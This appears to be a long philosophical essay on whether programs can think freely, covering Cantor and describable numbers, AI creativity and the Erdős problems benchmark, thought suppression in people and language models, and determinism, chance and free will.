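To think about a particular object, a thinker needs something that distinguishes it from all others. A description such as "the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter" can do this. Any description that someone can finish is a finite string of letters and symbols. We can list all such strings by length, starting with those of one character, and alphabetically within each length. Every string then has a numbered place in the list. Mathematicians call a collection *countable* if all its members can be given places in such a list.

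The real numbers, whose decimals may go on forever, are not countable. Georg Cantor gave the best-known proof of this in 1891. Suppose somebody claims to have a list of all the real numbers between 0 and 1, which begins like this:

| Place in the list | Number | Digit to change | New digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.**5**000… | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3**3**33… | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.14**1**5… | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.718**2**… | 2 | 1 |

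We take the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second, and so on, and change each digit to 1, or to 2 if it is already 1. This gives a new number that begins 0.1121…. It differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and from every other number on the list in the same way. So the new number is not on the list, and any other list would also be missing a number.

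If each description picks out at most one number, descriptions pick out only countably many numbers, so uncountably many have no description.

Almost all numbers have no description. We can cover the first number that has one with an interval of length 0.0005, the second with an interval half as long, and so on, halving the length each time. The lengths add up to 0.001, so a thousandth of the line between 0 and 1 is enough to cover every number that has a description. We can make the total as small as we like by starting with a shorter interval. The probability that a number picked at random has a description is therefore zero.

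The argument requires a language fixed in advance, with a definite rule for which description picks out which number. Without this requirement, "the number that Cantor's method produces from the list of describable numbers" seems to describe a number that has no description. The French mathematician Jules Richard published a puzzle of this kind in 1905. The usual solution is that the phrase relies on the rule, so it belongs to a richer language, which can't describe every number either. The rule is necessary. In 2013 Joel David Hamkins, David Linetsky and Jonas Reitz described models of set theory in which every real number has a definition. Cantor's method doesn't refute this, because the language of set theory can't state which definition goes with which number, so nobody working inside such a model could draw up the list.

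A program describes a number, such as π, by printing its digits. Turing pointed out in 1936 that the numbers a machine can compute in this way are countable, so most real numbers have no program that describes them.

Human thought may not escape this limit either. People don't depend only on descriptions, because they can look at a stick and think "that length". But looking doesn't fix a length to infinitely many decimal places, and the stick may not have such an exact length anyway. Even if someone knew the first twenty digits, uncountably many numbers would begin with them. A program with a camera could also point to the stick.

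It would be hard to find evidence that the mind grasps certain numbers directly, without describing them or pointing to anything, because a person who had grasped such a number couldn't tell anyone which one it was. A person also has only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime, so the human race will only ever single out finitely many numbers.

We can still think about the indescribable numbers *in general*, as anyone who follows Cantor's proof does. A program can check a formal version of the same proof.

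So premise 2 of the original argument must be weakened to say that people can think about anything they can describe or encounter. The weaker premise no longer separates people from programs, because a program can store any description that fits in its memory. A critic could reply that a stored description isn't about anything for the program, but this reply repeats the argument from aboutness, and freedom of range adds nothing to it.

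### Whether programs only recombine

A program that can store any description might still be unable to come up with the interesting ones by itself. Menuge argues, in a modern version of Lovelace's objection, that programs only recombine what people have already produced. He relies on Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity. *Combinatorial* creativity joins familiar ideas, as fusion cooking does. *Exploratory* creativity searches the possibilities that existing rules allow. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, as Einstein did when he gave up the assumption that space obeys Euclid's geometry.

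Menuge accepts that programs are capable of the first kind and some of the second. His example of the second is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. He thinks the greatest human ideas are different because they require a leap to a concept with no precedent.

Some of his examples weaken his argument because they only combine familiar ideas. He admires Leonardo da Vinci's design for an "aerial screw", an early and impractical helicopter, and reconstructs the reasoning behind it: there are flying creatures, and there are machines, so perhaps there can be flying machines. He also quotes J. R. R. Tolkien on how a fantasy writer can take the green from grass and put it on a man's face. Einstein and Gödel are better examples, since both changed assumptions that everyone else had worked within.

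Menuge's evidence about programs is "model collapse", in which a language model's text gets worse as each new version is trained on the previous version's output. In a 2024 experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, a passage about English architecture had degenerated into repeated mentions of jackrabbits by the ninth generation. Menuge concludes that these models pass on coherent information but don't originate it.

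The experiment does show that copying without correction accumulates errors. The same happens when people play a game of whispers, and nobody infers that people can't originate anything. Programs can also improve by using their own output if they get feedback on whether they have succeeded. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using the rules to determine who had won. It studied no human games, and went on to beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

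His other reason is that only an immaterial mind can form a universal concept such as greenness. This is close to Aquinas's argument about the general idea of a triangle. Both arguments have the same weakness, since a rule in a program can be general too.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a better test than stories or paintings, because they have no known solution to copy and software can check a proof written in a suitable language.

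Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presented a test that uses 68 of them. Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures progress in AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones that were still open in August 2026 and he thought were especially interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human who solved it could publish the solution in a leading journal.

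Five models each had one attempt at proving or disproving each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. They had no internet access or human help, but they could consult a stored collection of mathematical papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

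In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom also report less systematic attempts with the same model, some with much larger budgets. These brought the total number of solved problems to five, at a cost of over $220,000. Most of the remaining problems went unsolved over 172 attempts.

One of the five is a problem from 1931, when Erdős was eighteen, which he called perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example, since its sixteen selections give the totals 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16 = 0.5 for the first set and 7/16 = 0.4375 for the second. The smallest fraction previously achieved was about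 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as we like for suitable large *n*.

More solutions soon followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had given its programs 4,000 problems and claimed at least 372 solutions, 127 of them with machine-checkable proofs. OpenAI did not disclose which problems its programs failed to solve. Epoch AI's own figures are more useful for judging how often a program succeeds, because they include the failures.

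These results refute the claim that programs can only repeat their training data, since it contained no solutions to these problems, but not the claim that programs only recombine what is there. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that experts may need a long time to judge how new a solution is. Scientific American reports one such judgment, that the key step in another of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

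Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, which concerns how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

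If this is recombination, then recombination can achieve far more than Menuge suggests, and much of human mathematics consists of it too. But it isn't evidence of transformational creativity, because the models in Epoch AI's test worked on questions that Erdős and others had already asked, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. Still, very few people ever do what Einstein did, and the rest of us think too, so a critic can use transformational creativity to argue that programs are less creative than the greatest scientists, but not that they don't think.

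The results also have some bearing on whether a program can respond to reasons. In cases where Astra had no answer to imitate, its final proofs depended on which statements follow from which. It succeeded partly because it could test a proof in Lean and revise it, but it still had to find something worth testing.

The results don't show whether the model understood what it proved. Searle could accept all the proofs and keep his argument, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the answers.

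### Thoughts that come unchosen

Bloom chose the problems for the models, but nobody told them which approach to try first or when to abandon it. The software gave them a to-do list, a lasting memory and subordinate agents to which they could hand parts of the work. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra also paced its work by a display of how much money it had left. So Astra directed its own work towards a goal that someone else had set. Whether people do more than that depends on how much control they have over their own thinking.

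The British philosopher Galen Strawson thinks they have very little. He argued in 2003, in a paper called *Mental Ballistics or the Involuntariness of Spontaneity*, that most of our thoughts just happen to us. Suppose someone asks you to name a city, and you think of Cairo. You didn't first decide to think of Cairo and then do it. Strawson's general argument runs roughly like this:

1. To choose to have a particular thought, you must already have its content in mind.
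2. If you already have its content in mind, you have already had the thought.
3. So you can't choose to have a particular thought before it comes to you.

He did allow that thinkers can set their minds to a problem and drag their attention back when it wanders. But he considered this only a preparation for thinking, after which they have to wait and see what comes.

The American philosopher Alfred Mele replied with the exercise of thinking of seven animals whose names begin with "g". Nobody can decide in advance to think of a goat, because they would already have thought of one. But people can decide to come up with seven such animals, and do so by searching, keeping count, and rejecting repetitions. They don't choose which names come to mind, but they still complete the list intentionally.

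Wayne Wu, another philosopher of mental action, makes a similar point by asking which features of an act a person controls. Someone telling a friend about a holiday intends to describe the beach and so controls the topic, but their choice of words is mostly automatic. Wu thinks an act can be intentional because of the features the person controls, even if many others are automatic.

Strawson is right about individual thoughts, but his argument proves less about freedom of direction than it seems to. The woman who lay awake worrying about her rent could never choose a thought before having it. On a good night, though, she could decide to plan her garden and then do so, while on the night she worried she couldn't. Strawson's argument doesn't remove this difference in how well she controlled her thinking.

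If freedom of direction means setting a task, staying on it and noticing when one has strayed, a program can do all of this, at least in its behaviour. A critic will object that the program's task came from a user, while the woman set her own. But Strawson can reply, as before, that the idea of planning the garden also came to her without her choosing it in advance.

A critic who requires every thought in a chain to be chosen sets a standard that people also fail. It is more reasonable to require that a thinker's own goals determine what it thinks about. This would exclude a program whose only goal comes from the latest user's input, but not every possible program. Whether a program can meet this requirement depends on whether its goals can be its *own*, not on whether it is deterministic. Searle thinks that having goals of one's own requires original intentionality, and Kenny thinks it requires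 the ability to choose long-term goals.

### White bears and aquariums

Psychologists have measured how well people can direct their thoughts. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they thought of one. On average, the students thought of the bear more than once a minute.

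The same students then spent another five minutes trying to think of a white bear. They thought of it more often than a second group, who had been told to think of it from the start. Trying to suppress the thought seemed to have made it come back more strongly, which psychologists call a rebound. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some students a replacement thought, a red Volkswagen, to turn to whenever they thought of the bear. This reduced the rebound.

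Wegner later explained the effect by two processes. One looks for other things to think about. The other checks whether the forbidden thought has returned, which requires keeping some representation of it active. In a 2020 review of 31 studies, Deming Wang and colleagues found the rebound consistently, but the evidence was more mixed on whether suppression backfires while people are still doing it. People do have some control. Although the students couldn't keep the bear out of their minds, they thought of it less when they were avoiding it than when they were trying to think of it.

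Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried something similar with language models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), work that first appeared in 2025. He asked a model to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, he told it not to think about that word. He had already recorded the pattern of the model's internal activity when it was about to talk about aquariums, so he could measure how closely its activity resembled this pattern as it wrote the sentence. He used other unrelated words for comparison.

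In all the models he tested, the pattern was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, though even when told not to, the pattern stayed slightly above the level for unrelated words. The results were similar when the prompt merely promised a reward for thinking about the word. Prompts that just put the word in a positive or negative phrase had much less effect, so the models were responding to the instruction and not only to its tone. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the pattern faded before the last stage of processing, so it had practically no effect on what they wrote.

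This looks like partial control over something other than the output. But the mechanism that a model uses to talk about aquariums when asked may also produce this pattern, without any ability we would call directing one's thoughts. Exactly what the pattern represents is also uncertain.

A model has to process the word "aquariums" to follow the instruction "don't think about aquariums". This explains the traces of the forbidden word more simply than a rebound like the one in Wegner's white bear experiments. A good test for a rebound therefore needs to compare such prompts with ones that mention the word without forbidding it.

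Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) make this comparison in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, and told it to avoid mentioning certain concepts. They then used probes, as in the Othello experiment, to detect each concept, and left out any trial in which the model mentioned it anyway. The probes detected a forbidden concept much more readily than one the prompt had never raised. This was partly true even when the prompt only described the concept without naming it.

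But forbidding a concept didn't generally make it easier to detect than mentioning it did. At the last word of the prompt, the signal of a forbidden concept peaked in the first few layers of the network and then faded, whereas a concept that the model was free to discuss remained detectable in later layers. When the researchers averaged over all the words, the two signals were nearly equal. So the forbidden concept left a trace, but these results don't show the rebound that Wegner found. Also, Wegner told people not to *think* of a bear, while these models only had to avoid mentioning something, which a person can easily do while still thinking of it.

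Both the students and the models were following instructions about what to think, so the experiments measure how well a system can carry out such instructions, which is one part of freedom of direction. They don't test whether a system can choose a topic for itself.

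## Whether randomness matters and whether brains differ from programs

Premise 4 of the original argument says that a step is not free if rules fix it, and not free if chance decides it. Nothing in the premise restricts it to programs. Applied to thinkers of any kind, it becomes a dilemma:

1. If earlier causes determined a thought, it was not up to the thinker.
2. If they didn't, the thought came about by chance, so it was not up to the thinker either.
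3. Earlier causes either determined the thought or they didn't.
4. So no thought is ever up to the thinker.

Van Inwagen's consequence argument supports the first step. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the second point in 1748, when he wrote that liberty, if it means the absence of necessity, is the same thing as chance.

The dilemma is as much a problem for people as for programs. If events before her birth made the woman who lay awake think about her rent, she had no control over those events. If a random flicker in her brain had made her think about Jupiter instead, she would not have controlled that either.

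In *Free will and algorithms*, Calì quotes a thought experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which engineers try to install a "Free Willer" in a person. If the unit bases its actions on memories, habits or inherited tendencies, the result is determinism. To avoid this, it would have to ignore every past influence, and it is hard to see why anyone would want such a unit.

### Kane and the luck objection

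Robert Kane, an American philosopher, gave the best-known libertarian answer in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). He accepted that a person's character and motives may determine most of what they do, but he thought people are free only if some of their earlier choices were undetermined and helped to make them who they are. He called these choices "self-forming actions". On this view, Luther could have acted freely even if he was unable to withdraw his criticisms, provided undetermined choices had helped to make him that sort of man.

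Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and help, but also to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. Kane suggests that she tries at once to do the right thing and to hurry on, and that each effort gets in the way of the other. The conflict makes her brain magnify tiny undetermined events among her neurons, so nothing settles in advance which effort will succeed. Either way, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she had.

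Kane argues that a choice can be undetermined and still be up to the person who makes it. He gives the example of a man who, in a rage, brings his arm down on a glass table to break it. Chance events in the man's nerves may leave it open whether the blow will be hard enough, but if the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance broke it.

Critics reply to Kane that it is still a matter of luck *which* effort succeeds. Alfred Mele compares an agent with a counterpart in another possible world with exactly the same past up to the moment of choice. If one businesswoman stops and the other hurries on, nothing about their characters, reasons or efforts explains the difference. Van Inwagen, although an incompatibilist, raises a similar worry. He imagines God returning the universe a thousand times to its state just before a choice. If the businesswoman stopped in 503 of the replays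 and hurried on in 497, it would look as though she had a roughly even chance of each and no power to decide between them.

Kane answered that each outcome would still be the woman's own doing. He is right, and this shows that chance need not destroy responsibility. But the luck objection is about whether chance gives her *more* control than she would have without it, and Kane's example gives no reason to think it does.

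A program could also copy the structure of her choice. Two routines might each build a case for a different action, adding a random number of points at each step, and the program would take the action whose routine reached 100 first. The program meets Kane's condition if these routines count as efforts. If they don't, perhaps because they aren't about anything, the program fails the condition for a reason unrelated to determinism or chance.

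Chance would interfere with judgment. When the woman compared the dates of her wages and her rent, she needed those dates to determine her conclusion. If an undetermined event could have made her conclude the opposite, she would have been a worse judge.

### Turing's random element

In his 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behaviour of a programmed computer is completely determined. He saw two ways to reconcile the two. Our feeling of free will might be an illusion. Or we might really have free will, although nothing in our behaviour shows it, in which case even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be a "mere sham". He didn't know how anyone could decide between these possibilities.

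Turing said that a roulette wheel or radium might make a machine *look* free but would not solve the main problem of how to program it to think. Proudfoot suggests that Turing declined to call such a machine free because it could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped somewhere else.

Turing thought a random element could be useful. In 1950 he gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program could start at 51 and work upwards, or try numbers at random. The only solution is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. Systematic search is faster here, finding 81 on the thirty-first try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average. Random guessing does better when there are many solutions and the systematic search starts in a long stretch without any. Turing thought this was likely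 in learning, which he described as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher.

### What a coin can and can't compute

A fair coin can give a computer new methods, but it does not extend what the computer can work out. De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, including Claude Shannon, proved this in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956). Their theorem is about sets that a machine can list, but it also covers functions, because a function is a set of input-output pairs. If a program with a fair coin gives the right value of a function with probability above one half for every input, then some program without a coin always gives the right value.

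The proof works by trying every way the coin could fall:

1. Start with *n* = 1.
2. List all 2ⁿ possible sequences of *n* tosses, and run the coin-tossing program for *n* steps on each.
3. If more than half of the sequences have led to the same answer, print it and stop. Otherwise, add 1 to *n* and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose a program gives the right answer if the first toss is heads (H). If it is tails (T), the program tosses again and gives the right answer on heads and a wrong one on tails. Counting each toss as one step, the simulation goes like this:

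| *n* | Sequences | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, T | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | HH, HT, TH, TT | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The simulation continues while the right answer has only one of two votes, because that is not more than half, and prints the answer once it has three of four. The method works in general because the wrong answers have a combined probability of less than one half, so they can never have a majority. The right answer's share keeps growing towards its full probability, which is more than one half, so it must eventually pass one half.

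The theorem also covers a coin-tossing program that has only a small chance, say 1 per cent, of printing a particular endless sequence. Some opening run of tosses must raise that chance above one half. A program without a coin can have that run built in and then print, at each position in the sequence, the symbol that most continuations of the run would produce.

The coin may still be useful in practice. Phillips points out in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the theorem, that the result doesn't cover speed. Simulating a program that tosses a coin 300 times could mean running about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are often better methods than running every sequence. In the 1970s mathematicians found fast ways to test whether a number is prime by using random choices, and in 2002 three Indian computer scientists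 found a method that is fast, at least in theory, without them.

Tossing a coin forever would also almost certainly produce a sequence that no program without a coin could generate. As with the real numbers that nobody can describe, this is because there are only countably many programs.

This fact is compatible with the theorem, although Phillips thinks it makes the theorem "nonsense". The theorem is about a *particular* answer or sequence that the machine has some chance of producing. The coin is almost certain to produce some sequence that no program could, but each such sequence has a probability of zero, so nobody could use the coin to get the one they wanted. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges quotes Jack Copeland as saying that no universal Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of a computer with an infinite store and a random element. That is true of the whole endless run, but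 a program could store any finite part of it as a list, and no person or computer lasts long enough to use more than a finite part.

The theorem holds only if the coin's probability of heads is a number that a program can compute, such as one half. If the probability were an uncomputable number, the proportion of heads would gradually reveal its digits, and a machine could print a sequence that no ordinary program could. Finding the first twenty binary digits would take about a trillion tosses. Nobody has found such a coin in a brain or anywhere else, and anyone who found one could connect it to a computer.

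### How a language model chooses a word

Language models use chance in a more modest way. Suppose that a model has to complete the sentence "The farmer saddled the", and that its calculations give three possible words the scores 2, 1 and 0. The software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the *temperature*:

```
probability of a word = e^(its score / temperature)
                        divided by the total of this quantity for all the words
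```

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. At temperature 1, the three quantities are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of the first word is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. Halving the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before the calculation, which makes the favourite even more likely:

| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
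|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| pony | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| camel | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, "horse" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.67, "pony" those from 0.67 to 0.91, and "camel" the rest, so a draw of 0.70 gives "pony". At temperature 0.5, "horse" covers everything up to 0.87, so the same draw gives "horse". Before the draw, the scores already reflect whatever makes "horse" a better completion than "camel".

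The draw usually comes from a pseudorandom generator. A very small one might work like this:

```
next number = the remainder when 5 × (last number) + 3 is divided by 16
seed 7:         6,     1,      8,   11, ...
divided by 16:  0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875, ...
```

If the model completed the sentence four times at temperature 1 with these draws, it would write "horse", "horse", "horse" and "pony", and it would write the same sequence every time the generator started from seed 7. This generator repeats after sixteen numbers. Those used in practice produce many more before repeating, and *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* notes that a machine with a finite lifetime needs only a finite supply of numbers.

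At temperature 0, the software always takes the word with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which a model called Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All of them began with the same 102 words or fragments, ending with "in" after Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. Then 992 of the responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

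The cause was rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. When Thinking Machines used software that kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

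So this variation wasn't due to chance in the sense that matters here. The other users' requests are part of the input *x* in the formula *s'* = *f*(*s*, *x*), and the same requests in the same batches would have given the same results. The model could have written "New York City" instead of "Queens" only if the server had been more or less busy.

### Whether chance could make the difference

Raising a language model's temperature from 0 to 1 doesn't change how it scores the next word. It only means that the model sometimes writes a word with a lower score. If the model didn't understand a sentence about a farmer at temperature 0, picking "pony" at random won't make it understand. Anyone who says that fixed steps are what keep the model from thinking at temperature 0 has to explain why this randomness would matter.

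A proposal Turing made in about 1951 strengthens this point. He suggested giving each learning machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices. An experimenter could guide one machine's development by faking ten of the digits. Turing noted that about one in 1,024 machines with random tapes would have the same ten digits by chance, and would develop at least as well.

Two such machines could have identical tapes, one produced by tossing a coin and the other taken from an experimenter's list. Given the same training, they would go through the same states and give the same answers. It would be very strange if one of them had thought its way through a problem and the other had not. On a selection-based theory of content, two machines in the same state can differ in what their states are about, as the trained model and its accidental copy do, but these two have had the same training and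 differ only in where their digits came from.

A libertarian can object that freedom depends on what *could* have happened as well as on what did. If the coin was undetermined, the machine with the coin had other futures open to it and its twin did not. This difference is real, but it gives the machine only a minimal freedom to think otherwise.

Calì reaches a similar conclusion about chess. If Deep Blue had played one random move after every twelve good ones, the random move would have been no freer than the others. He asks whether a computer could deliberately play a bad move, as a champion might to let a promising young opponent win. Chess software for beginners already plays weak moves by design. It is harder to say whether a program could lose for the young player's sake. It would need a goal of its own and some understanding of what losing means to someone else, and choosing moves at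 random would give it neither.

### The parity reply

If chance can't rescue the program, it can't rescue the brain either. This leads to the most common reply to arguments from determinism and chance:

1. Events in a brain, like events in a computer, are determined, random or a mixture of both.
2. If this prevents a computer from thinking, it also prevents a brain from thinking.
3. People think with their brains.
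4. So it doesn't prevent a computer from thinking.

*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, by the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum, takes an extreme version of this position. It defines free will as the ability to violate physics, and concludes that no animal or machine has it. The Blums think quantum physics doesn't change this, because it only replaces a fixed outcome with a random selection from fixed probabilities. Few libertarians would accept the definition, since they can hold, as Steward does, that the laws of physics leave more than one future open. But the parity reply doesn't depend on the definition, because if the laws leave more than one future open for a brain, they might do the same for a machine.

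The parity reply also assumes less than Turing's argument in *Can Digital Computers Think?* He reasoned that if brains are a sort of machine, a large enough computer with the right program could imitate one. This requires the brain's behaviour to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and Turing noted that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied this because of quantum physics. The parity reply holds even if Eddington was right, because a brain that nobody could predict would still be subject to determinism or chance.

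The fact that brains obey physics proves only that one argument against thinking programs fails. Rivers and sponges obey physics too, and nobody concludes from this that they think. It also doesn't answer Searle, who agrees that brains are machines and objects to programs for a different reason.

One possible difference between programs and brains is that people choose a program's rules, while nobody chose the laws of nature that brains follow. Being subject to somebody else's plan does seem worse than being subject to physics. But developers don't choose a language model's numerical settings one by one, and parents plan parts of their children's education. More importantly, this objection is about whose purposes a program serves. It applies equally to a program that makes some choices at random, and it gives no reason to think that determined steps can't be thoughts.

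A critic who keeps premise 4 but still holds that people think must therefore show that something in people escapes the dilemma. There are three kinds of proposal for what this might be, and each raises the question of whether a machine could have it too.

### A mind outside physics

The critic can deny that people think with their brains alone. Eddington wrote in 1928 that a mental decision directly determines how certain atoms in the brain behave. Turing himself held in "Nature of Spirit", an early unpublished essay that Proudfoot quotes, that we have a will that controls atoms in part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. His later writings contain no serious trace of this view.

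Eddington accepted that the mind would have to "tamper with the odds on atomic behaviour", and called this one of the most dubious points in the theory. Suppose that an atomic event with a probability of one half decides whether a woman's arm goes up. If she resolves to raise it ten times and the odds stay the same, she has one chance in 1,024 of succeeding every time. Since people can raise their arms whenever they like, the mind would have to change the odds. Physicists could in principle detect such a change, but no accepted experiment has found one.

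An immaterial mind faces the same dilemma as a brain, because either its earlier states determine its decisions or they don't.

It is also not obvious that only people could have such a mind. Turing answered the objection that God has given souls only to human beings by saying that it limited God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant. As a young man, Turing thought that a body attracts a spirit because it is alive, which would exclude computers, but he did not explain why being alive should matter.

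### Chance in the brain

There is good evidence that brains are noisy. In 1954 José del Castillo and Bernard Katz reported that nerve endings in frog muscle release their chemical signal in small packets, and that the number of packets varies unpredictably from one impulse to the next. At many connections between neurons in the brain, an impulse often releases no packets.

But noise isn't always important or undetermined. Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same electric current into neurons in slices of rat brain. When the current was constant, the timing of the neurons' impulses varied a good deal. When it fluctuated, as natural signals do, the timing was often repeatable to within a thousandth of a second. Much of the noise in a neuron comes from heat making molecules jostle each other. Nobody could predict the molecules' movements in practice, but earlier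 causes could still determine them.

Quantum events are better candidates for real chance, although some interpretations of quantum physics are fully deterministic. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in neurons would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, far too fast to play a part in thinking. His result counts against the idea that the brain is a quantum computer, but it doesn't rule out that a random quantum event occasionally affects whether a neuron fires. Occasional events aren't enough for Kane, who needs chance to play a part at just those moments when people are torn between two choices. He regarded whether it does as a question for scientists, and there is no direct evidence for it yet.

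If randomness in the brain were what made people think, it would be the easiest of the proposed requirements for thought to build into a machine. Companies already sell devices that turn quantum events into random digits. Engineers design digital circuits to suppress noise, but they can let it in wherever they want it.

One difference would remain, since a digital computer moves between separate states, while a nerve impulse can vary continuously in size. Turing considered this objection in 1950 and compared the brain with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also works with continuous quantities. Such a machine might give a slightly wrong value for π. Turing pointed out that a digital computer couldn't predict the exact answer but could give one of the right sort, by choosing at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. An observer would then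 find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The same method might produce the right sort of behaviour for a brain, though that alone wouldn't show that the computer was thinking.

### Agents as causes

The last proposal, called agent causation, rejects the choice between determinism and chance. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1964 that some events are caused by a *person*, rather than by earlier events or chance. On this view, when the businesswoman stops to help, no state of her brain or character makes her stop, and she doesn't stop by chance. She causes it herself, and nothing causes her to do so.

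If people have this power, the second step of the dilemma is false. But it is hard to say what the power is. The English philosopher C. D. Broad objected that a person who has existed for years can't, just by existing, explain why an event happened at one moment and not at another. The luck objection also applies here. If Mele's two businesswomen have the same past and the same reasons, and each causes her own choice, nothing about either of them explains why one used her power to stop and the other to hurry on. Defenders answer that exercising the power *is* control, so there is nothing further to explain. They may be right, but to agree with them we have to accept the very thing that seemed puzzling.

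Whether a machine could have the power of agent causation depends on where that power comes from. Timothy O'Connor, who defends agent causation, thinks that it emerges from the way certain physical systems are organised. If so, a machine with the right organisation might have it too, unless it can emerge only from living tissue. Someone who thinks that only an immaterial soul can have it is again assuming a mind outside physics. One could also argue that machines aren't agents because their states aren't about anything, but that argument rests on intentionality, and agent causation adds nothing to it.

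Calì argues that what he calls ambitious free will, if it exists at all, can never be reproduced in a machine, because we don't know what it is and so don't know what to reproduce. But he also allows that engineers might reproduce it if we came to understand it, so his argument better supports the claim that we can't reproduce it yet than the claim that we never will. Even the weaker claim is doubtful, because people can make things they don't understand, just as parents have always produced thinkers without knowing what freedom is.
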